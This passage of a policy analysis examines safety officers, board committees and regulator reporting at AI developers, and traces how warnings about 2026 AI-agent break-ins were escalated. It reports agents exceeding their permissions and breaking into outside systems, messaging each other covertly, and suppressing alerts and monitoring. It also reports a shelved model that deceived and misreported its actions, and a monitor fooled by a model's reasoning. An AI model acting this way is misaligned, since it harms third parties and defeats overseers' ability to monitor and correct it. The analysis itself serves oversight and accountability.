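The main federal proposal comes close to requiring a designated officer but does not. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would make large developers publish a safety framework that covers "internal governance practices" and hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for implementation" of the framework.

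This wording comes almost directly from the auditing provision of California's SB 1047. Another clause of that bill would have required the company to designate the people the auditor checked on. The FRONTIER Act keeps the auditor's check but does not require the company to designate anyone. A developer with no such person would not break the law, but the auditor would presumably mention it in the report, which the company would have to publish with any permitted redactions. That might be enough to make most companies appoint someone.

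The bill requires outsiders, not the developer's executives, to sign certifications. The lead auditor certifies the results of the yearly audit. The largest developers must also hire a licensed verification organisation, whose lead partner certifies that its reports are accurate and omit nothing material. The developer only has to name three contacts for the government, as in New York. The bill contains no internal reporting duty and no whistleblower protections. Employees could use a confidential reporting mechanism open to the public, but officials would not have to review their reports.

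Under the bill, the outside verifier therefore has the direct line to the regulator, and that line is strong. The requirement applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier can demand access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it must report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften the report first.

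Shorter deadlines apply when circumstances change. If a verifier decided on 1 March that its earlier approval of a company's safeguards was no longer valid, it would have to send a new report by 8 March. The company would have until 15 March to tell the verifier its plan and until 29 March to respond to the department, with the verifier's opinion of the plan. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model, and anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed someone else to, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

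The usual weakness of a direct line to a regulator is that the officer works for the company being reported. The verifier only partly avoids this, because the developer still chooses and pays it. The verifier also has no direct line to the board. It sends its full reports to "the developer", and the bill does not require anyone to pass them on to the directors. Directors could read the summary and redacted copy of each regular report, which the company must publish within 30 days. But the public version can leave out trade secrets and security details, and the company does not have to publish the urgent reports.

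The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits, or report incidents to government. A state could perhaps still require a safety officer who reports to the board, since that is not one of the barred obligations. Requiring the officer to report incidents to the state would be much harder to defend. SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive because it also falls outside the barred categories, but a developer might argue that the monthly updates to employees required by SB 53 count as disclosures about risk management.

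### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. The accord came after the summer's attacks by AI agents on other organisations and commits the companies to ensure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.

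The companies agreed to four layers of control. First, they will monitor their models during training and deployment. Second, an internal team will check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee will supervise this work. The teams that run the controls and both the internal and outside auditors will report to the committee, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee must also ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

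This arrangement gives the board a better direct line than any of the American bills does. The committee hears from three groups, one of them outside the company, so a single executive would struggle to control everything the directors learn. The committee is also responsible for the response to what it hears, whereas SB 53 lets directors receive an employee's warning and do nothing.

The main weakness of the Accord is that nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditors and there is no common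 method of testing. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

The text quoted in the press also names no responsible person, sets no deadlines and does not define "independent". American fund rules disqualify directors who have certain ties to the fund's manager, but the Accord has no equivalent test. Independence is difficult at a company such as Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can decide who sits on the board.

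Ordinary company law may help enforce the promise. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for managers to report problems to it. The court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning about the risks most central to the business. If a developer announced a safety committee and never formed one, shareholders would have useful evidence for a similar case. But such cases are hard to win, and shareholders usually bring them after the harm has happened.

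### Names, boards and regulators

The table compares the laws and proposals by the roles and reporting lines they would create. It leaves out incident reports that the company itself must make.

| Text | Is a person named? | Board line | Regulator line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes, senior staff | No | Yearly statement signed by a top executive | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Yes, senior staff | No | No | Replaced before taking effect |
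| RAISE Act, final | Only a contact for inquiries | No | Contact receives questions | In force from January 2027 |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes, one corporate officer | No | No | Proposal |
| EU Code | Yes, though the company chooses which posts | Yes, for whoever provides assurance | No | Voluntary, but supports compliance with a binding law |
| FRONTIER Act | Only contacts for inquiries | No | Yes, for an outside verifier | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
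| White House Accord | No | Yes, for internal teams and outside auditors | No | Voluntary |

None of these texts gives one person a direct line to both the board and the regulator. The two newest American ones, the Accord and the FRONTIER Act, would fit together quite easily, however. The Accord acknowledges that its steps may one day belong in law, and Congress could require the FRONTIER Act's verifier to send each report to the Accord's board committee as well as to the Commerce Department. The directors would then know that the government had read the same warning, which would make it much riskier to ignore. An outside verifier would still need someone inside the company to explain where to look, and neither text gives any employee that job.

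## Safety officers and board committees that AI developers have created

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a person or committee the power to hold back a model, although no law required them to. A senior employee at Anthropic shares this power with the chief executive. OpenAI has given it to a board committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

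Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first holder was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was also chief technology officer. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reported that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Anthropic's current policy does not name the holder.

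Both men also had senior jobs building the models that the officer might have to hold back, so they were more like accountable managers than independent officers. Kaplan helped discover how models improve with more computing power, so he would be hard to mislead about a test result, but a chief science officer also wants the next model to be built. The EU Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, recommends that the executive who checks on risk not run research or product development. Anthropic may have given that job to somebody else, but its policy does not describe such a role.

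Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models and receives reports of possible breaches of the policy. The officer also reviews major contracts, which is useful because a deal could commit the company to a launch before testing is finished. Other duties include interpreting the policy and checking whether it has enough resources.

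The officer's main decision concerns each Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of Anthropic's models that the company publishes every three to six months. Internal experts write the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them. If both must approve, the officer has a veto, but using it would mean defying the chief executive, who probably decides the officer's future at the company.

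Anthropic's board usually learns of a decision after the two executives have made it, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The executives must promptly send both bodies their decision, the report and the internal criticism. Including the criticism is good because it lets the directors see which objections the executives rejected.

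The board and the trust must approve the Risk Report themselves when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also describes this requirement. Every developer can make that argument about its competitors, so it makes sense to take the decision away from the executives.

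Anthropic must commission an outside review of a report if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. The reviewer can receive the report a week after the board does and then has 30 days to comment, so the comments may reach the directors 37 days after the report. By then the executives have already made their decision. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing these reviews before the board considers the report.

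At least 200 employees also receive the complete report, so an engineer who ran one of the tests can check whether the conclusion matches the results. This takes little effort and helps protect against the softened summaries that keep warnings from getting through in other industries.

### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. The table compares the current text with version 2.2, which Anthropic adopted in May 2025.

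| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's purpose | Reduce catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure the policy works | Implement the policy |
| Test for going ahead | The model is well below a danger threshold, or the required safeguards are in place | The chief executive and officer find the risk assessment adequate |
| When the board and trust learn of a decision to deploy | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after the executives approve the Risk Report, unless the board and trust must approve it themselves |
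| Breach of the policy that poses a material risk | The officer must promptly notify the board | The company must promptly notify the board once it has substantiated a report |

The last row matters most for escalation. Under version 2.2, a named person was responsible for making sure the board heard about serious breaches. Now the company has that duty, and it begins only after somebody has investigated a report and confirmed it. The board also gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unconfirmed ones, so an unfinished investigation could keep a serious report from the directors for about three months, but not indefinitely.

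The officer also has fewer firm rules to cite under the new policy. The old policy required Anthropic to restrict deployment and further training if it could not show that a model was safe enough under the rules. When a model only just passed, the officer could limit how much further the company trained it before adding stronger safeguards. The officer could once tell the chief executive that a rule had not been met, but now has to persuade him that the risks outweigh the benefits.

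Anthropic's reason for the rewrite was that a company that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful competitors. This is a serious argument against promising to pause regardless of what others do. But it does not justify removing the officer's personal duty to notify the board, since that duty would not put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

Some of the changes strengthened oversight. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the right to request outside reviews, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. Staff can now choose who receives a report about a breach, and the options must include at least one executive who does not work under the officer.

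### OpenAI's committee, advisory group and head of preparedness

When OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member. He left the committee that September. The committee, which could previously only make recommendations, then gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI chose Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, to chair the committee. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, so much of its information comes from the people whose decisions it reviews. American fund directors have the same problem, but a compliance officer must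 meet them without management present.

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. He led research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the foundation and the company, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is keeping his government job but will not take part there in any model evaluations or in anything that concerns OpenAI.

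In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Since the board chose him, it was probably not looking for a quiet member. He can also question a test result without an executive explaining it to him, which few directors in any industry could do.

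The Safety Advisory Group sits between the testers and the committee. Management selects its members from OpenAI's staff, and the company has not published a full list of them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject the recommendation. The committee can review that decision and ask for reports, and the board can reverse the decision. The committee's right to ask for reports is weaker than a requirement that management send it every rejected recommendation. British nuclear operators have roughly that duty to their regulator.

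The head of preparedness leads the work to test for severe dangers and prepare safeguards against them. The post has changed hands often. Aleksander Mądry, its first holder, moved to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela later took over the work, but by July 2025 he had become head of recruiting. That December Altman advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus shares, and in February 2026 he announced that Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, would fill it.

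OpenAI went at least half a year without a permanent head of preparedness while it was releasing increasingly capable models. Other people did the testing in the meantime, and the advisory group continued to exist. The directors of Silicon Valley Bank may have similarly assumed that others could cover for their missing risk officer. OpenAI's published framework did not require it to fill the post by a deadline or to tell anyone outside the company that it was vacant.

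### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a business called OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had spent about a year reviewing the plan. OpenAI made several commitments to them in return for their not opposing it:

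- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the foundation and oversees safety across the whole organisation.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend that board's meetings and see its information on safety.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the interests of shareholders.
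- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not also be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must give notice of significant changes to its governance.

The second commitment gives the committee more freedom than a compliance officer normally has, because the committee doesn't have to find that anyone broke a rule. The fifth is modest, because most of the foundation's directors can still sit on the company's board, and they would be reviewing their own decisions if the committee appealed to them. Christiano appears to have become the second separate director about seven weeks before the deadline.

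Kolter told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2025), that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. That slightly understates their effect. Before October 2025, OpenAI could have abolished the committee by a board vote. Doing so now would break a commitment to two officials who can take the company to court.

The commitments still do not give the committee a direct line to regulators. OpenAI has to report changes in its structure, but Kolter has no published duty to tell either attorney general that management ignored a warning or that the committee stopped a model's release.

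### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

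The model was also worse at staying within the limits of its task. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, it went ahead with work without asking the user's permission. It sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning less likely to give up when it met an obstacle. The two results may be connected, since a model that tries harder to finish a task has more chances to exceed its permissions.

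The tests found a problem before release, as a safety officer would want, and somebody acted on it the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, even though this left the company with one fewer product for the event. The commercial sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and it said others would follow soon. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after its agents' attacks that summer, so releasing a model that exceeded its permissions would have been unusually risky for its reputation.

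It is much less clear who made the decision. The press accounts attribute it to "OpenAI" or "the company", as does *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision. None of these accounts describes any role for the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group or the head of preparedness.

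The committee should have had a role, since Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, a Spanish version of a TechCrunch report, describes it as having the final say on releases. The committee may have ordered the delay, agreed to it or only heard about it. Executives may also have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to refuse it, and that kind of influence would leave no record. The decision is therefore good evidence that bad test results can stop a release at OpenAI, but it is no evidence either way about the committee's influence.

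This is hard to resolve because OpenAI usually keeps the committee's proceedings confidential. In 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing that confidentiality. Some secrecy is reasonable, since executives may speak more frankly in private and the details of a dangerous capability can help attackers. But OpenAI had already published its reasons for shelving this model, so disclosing a committee vote on it would not have helped attackers.

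The decision also applied only to public release. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. A model that fails this higher standard may still run on OpenAI's own computers. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but its clearest published power is to halt a release, which does not affect a model that staff are already using.

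### Five developers compared

The other large developers have published less about who is responsible. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on the safety frameworks and related statements they published in 2025. "Not public" means the company did not disclose the arrangement in those documents, though it may exist.

| Company | Named person or body | Board line | Regulator line | Who can remove the person |
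|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, with no name in the current policy | Yes, usually after the decision | None for the officer | Not public |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter; head of preparedness | The committee belongs to the foundation's board; the head of preparedness's line is not public | None for either | The foundation's board for committee members; presumably management for the head of preparedness |
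| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg | Not public | None for Legg; the company aims to tell authorities about severe risks it has not controlled | Not public |
| Meta | Senior leaders decide, but nobody named for catastrophic risk | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for particular dangers, not named | Not public | None for the risk owners; the company may alert police to an imminent threat | Not public |

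None of the five companies answers every question that an American investment fund would have to answer, and none has published a rule that protects a safety officer from dismissal by the chief executive. As far as is publicly known, no signatory of the White House Accord has set up a new committee since September 2026 to meet its promise of independent board oversight, though OpenAI could plausibly use its existing committee.

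Meta's row is blank even though the company already protects its privacy officers in this way. Since 2020, a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has required Meta to have privacy compliance officers whom only an independent board committee can remove. Those officers and Mark Zuckerberg must each certify compliance to the agency every quarter. This is almost exactly the role that no AI developer has created for dangerous AI models. Meta agreed to the settlement, which included a $5 billion penalty, after regulators accused it of breaking earlier privacy promises.

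### Should the roles stay voluntary?

Companies can fill a voluntary post with someone who knows the subject. Kaplan and Christiano are among the leading researchers in their fields, and few regulators could hire either of them full-time. An insider can also examine a model during training, but an official may not hear of it until shortly before release. Companies can act quickly, too. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra without a hearing or an appeal, while American nuclear rules can allow a supplier more than two months to report a dangerous valve.

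These are good reasons to put the officer inside the company, but the role doesn't have to be voluntary. UK banks choose their own senior managers and American funds choose their own compliance officers, but both must follow rules about approval, duties and dismissal. A law could let Anthropic appoint Kaplan and still require him to tell the board about a serious breach.

A better argument for voluntary roles is that companies can change them quickly. Nobody knows yet which duties an AI safety officer most needs, and a law written in 2023 might have required the wrong ones. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. If each change had needed legislation, it could not have let its trust control the choice of outside reviewers so quickly.

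Anthropic used the same freedom to remove the officer's personal duty to notify the board. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This process is a real check, but everyone involved belongs to the organisation, and the public learns of a change only when it takes effect or shortly before. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate documents, so California may not be able to enforce the duties in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

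The committee's members are even easier to replace. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute was more about trust in Altman than about a particular model, but any current committee member considering blocking an important release will remember it, and the committee's formal power to block releases is worth less if using it is likely to end its members' careers.

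OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general are a compromise between the two positions. OpenAI still chooses the committee's members and decides how they work, so it keeps the expertise and the access. But the states have made it much harder to abolish the committee or remove its power to halt a release. They secured these commitments because OpenAI needed their cooperation to restructure. Developers that did not begin as charities have no such reason to seek an attorney general's permission.

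Christiano suggested in his statement that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI's committee cannot meet that standard while its decisions are secret. Each year it could publish how many releases it reviewed and how many it delayed or changed, without describing any of them.

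## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about escalation

Between January and July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during training and safety tests. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. Neither company intended the break-ins, and some victims did not hear about them for months.

Three cases have enough public dates to show where the warnings stopped being passed on. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Starting in January, Anthropic's models broke into several organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

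A company fails to detect a problem when evidence of it is in the company's records but nobody notices. It fails to escalate when somebody notices but the people with the power to act don't hear about the problem or don't see why it matters. It fails to disclose when it understands the problem but doesn't tell the victim or the authorities.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests |
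|---|---|---|---|
| First sign in the company's records | 19 June | 8 May | January |
| Staff first noticed something | By 12 August | About 26 May | 23 July |
| Staff understood what had happened | By 12 August | 20 July | 24 July for three incidents, August for a fourth |
| Senior executives knew | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Board knew | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Company told the victim | 10 September | 20 July | 27 July for two victims, later for the others |
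| Company told a government | 10 September, since the victim was a government agency | Not public | Not public |
| Public announcement | Late September | 21 July | 30 July for three incidents, later for the fourth |

Most of these dates come from the two companies. The Medicare case has the best independent record, because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages in November. The messages show what the government did after OpenAI contacted it, but little of what was discussed inside OpenAI.

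| Delay | Length | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare: from the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | Up to 54 days | Detection |
| Medicare: from that record until OpenAI emailed the agency | At least 29 days | Disclosure |
| Medicare: from the email until the prime minister's office heard | 9 days | Escalation, inside the Australian government |
| Hugging Face: from staff noticing unauthorised internet access until the break-in | About 46 days | Escalation |
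| Hugging Face: from the break-in until the alert that led OpenAI to it | 8 days | Detection |
| Anthropic: from the January incident until its discovery | At least 182 days | Detection |
| Anthropic: from the earliest April incident until its discovery | 85 to 114 days | Detection |
| Anthropic: from discovery of the first three incidents until it told two victims | 3 days | Disclosure, though the delay was short |

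### The Medicare portal

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age's account of the released documents, reports that the agent was researching medical spending when it got into the portal and retrieved data, some of it not public. This was early on 19 June in Australia and still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach by the Australian date, or 84 by the American one.

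Probably nobody at OpenAI knew about the breach for the first 54 days, so no reporting line or anonymous channel could have shortened that period. The company found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack prompted a search of old records. A board could have ordered such a search earlier, but it would have needed a reason to.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman had declined to appear. Kwon testified that OpenAI had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting the affected organisations, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. He said the company had learned it was better to tell people early, even with partial information.

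Kwon also conceded that OpenAI had treated the breach as a technical matter and should have contacted officials directly, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, a Turkish account of the Guardian's report. This helps explain why the email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. An email like that is a poor way to tell a government that your own agent has used a flaw to get into its computers, though it is a normal way to report a flaw in somebody else's software.

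A direct line to a regulator, with a reporting deadline, could have shortened this delay. Counting from 12 August, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before the email, and the 48-hour deadline that California now proposes would have fallen on 14 August. But those reports would have gone to California, and someone there would have had to warn Australia.

A direct line to the board might also have helped. Directors are more likely than security engineers to see that a break-in at a foreign government's health agency is a political matter, although they might have wanted to wait for more facts. The anonymous channel would probably have been too slow. If an engineer had used it on 12 August to object to the delay, OpenAI could have waited until 30 September to share the complaint with its directors, 20 days after the agency learned of the break-in.

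Services Australia then had its own escalation problem. Its security staff saw the email during a daily check of the inbox, about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident's impact "low", told the national signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September. A duty to report works much better if the company knows which official to call and that official knows whom to tell next.

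Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. OpenAI deserves some credit for sending it, but Australia depended on the company's willingness to report itself. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

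OpenAI had been slow to disclose another incident. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a German wiki to exchange messages. OpenAI discussed the case publicly only after a Reuters story. It then said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

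### Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem well before the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes three occasions:

- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. On-call staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
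- On 5 July, after a server failed, staff found that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, made repairs and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day.

OpenAI acknowledges that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why agents' messages to each other mattered. By then, the on-call staff had known about the board for eight days and the internal team for about 40 days. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

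Nothing published so far suggests that a manager suppressed a warning or that anyone was afraid to give one. An anonymous channel mainly helps people who fear the consequences of speaking, so it probably would have done little here. SB 53 also sets a high threshold for what an employee can report through its channel.

Giving staff the right to go to the board would not have been enough either. Staff who didn't think the agents' behaviour justified stopping a test were unlikely to think it worth raising with a director. A direct line to a regulator would have had the same problem, and it would also have been slow. Even if the alert of 27 June had been reportable under SB 53, OpenAI would have had until 12 July to report it, and the agents were inside Hugging Face by then.

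An independent officer who had to review every unauthorised act by an agent, however minor, would have had a better chance. At OpenAI, such an officer, modelled on Germany's nuclear safety officer, could have compared the May observations with the June alert two weeks before the attack. The officer would still have needed to understand what they meant and quickly reach somebody who could stop the tests.

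When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is close to the burden of proof that a nuclear licence should put on an operator. By the company's own estimate, its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but an earlier alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did on 27 June.

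The company is also writing a protocol that will specify which behaviour requires escalation and who can pause a test or isolate a system. The published outline includes telling affected organisations "where appropriate" but sets no deadline for telling the board or a government. It mentions the Safety and Security Committee's oversight but not the date the committee first heard about the attack.

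OpenAI was slow to detect the attack but disclosed it quickly once it understood what had happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies compared findings, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably involved. It told the public on 21 July.

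Only part of this account has been independently checked. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their study concentrates on how the agents worked together. OpenAI is the only source for the dates and decisions that matter most for escalation, in May, June and early July. It had little obvious reason to invent missed warnings, but it may have left some out.

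### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic began searching its old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its models were supposed to attack fictional companies in a closed environment, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet. The two victims that Anthropic reached on 27 July had not noticed anything.

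Anthropic's records already contained a warning. In one test, the model wrote early in its reasoning that its next step would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, and then it took that step. A software registry automatically removed the harmful package about an hour after the model published it, but the removal did not alert anyone at Anthropic.

A reporting line or channel could have helped only if someone had read the records, and someone may have. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, the company that built the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. He also asked for Anthropic's rules on telling its leaders and governments about incidents. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered the first question and had not fully answered the second. If an Irregular employee did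 notice something, the failure was partly one of escalation, and SB 53 would not have given that employee the right to use Anthropic's channel or protected them for reporting.

A direct line to a regulator could have helped Anthropic if the regulator had passed on lessons from another company's report, as happens among German nuclear plants. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic's search within two days. If OpenAI had reported its agents' unauthorised internet access in late May, and a regulator had told other developers to check for the same thing, Anthropic might have started its search up to eight weeks earlier. That might have prevented one of the breaches, which Casar's letter dates to June. However, OpenAI's staff would first have had to recognise that the May observations were worth reporting, and they did not.

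The first search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of another model. Anthropic's later assessment of all four says the company found this one in August while assembling records for METR to review, so the outside review improved detection before METR had reported anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

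METR's agreement with Anthropic is also broader than the review OpenAI commissioned. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and it can interview employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. That should let METR find out whether anyone had noticed a problem and whom they told. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

Anthropic tested whether the monitoring it added after the incidents would have caught them. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that review a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the published package incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated. The monitor relied on the account of the model it was checking, as the master of the Herald relied on the crewman at the doors.

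Anthropic told two victims within three days of finding the incidents and the public within six, and it later had to correct its account. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' behaviour. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and it regrets making strong claims about what they believed before finishing its analysis. OpenAI might also have had to correct itself if it had contacted Australia early, but that would have done much less harm than leaving Services Australia to run a vulnerable portal for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach.

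### Did SB 53 require a report?

The Medicare and Anthropic incidents probably did not meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack did. Three of the law's four categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and there is no public evidence that any of the incidents caused any of these.

That leaves the fourth category, deception by a model to get around its developer's controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around OpenAI's controls, and the exception for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, since this test measured hacking skill. OpenAI could argue that breaking through a control is not the same as deceiving the company. The state would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and could cite OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot". If the attack qualified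 and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report to the Office of Emergency Services was due by 4 August. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent one.

The Medicare agent got into a government's system, but nothing published shows that it deceived OpenAI. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

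In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, which is closer to the fourth category. That might qualify even if no one was injured, but the state would still have to show the higher catastrophic risk.

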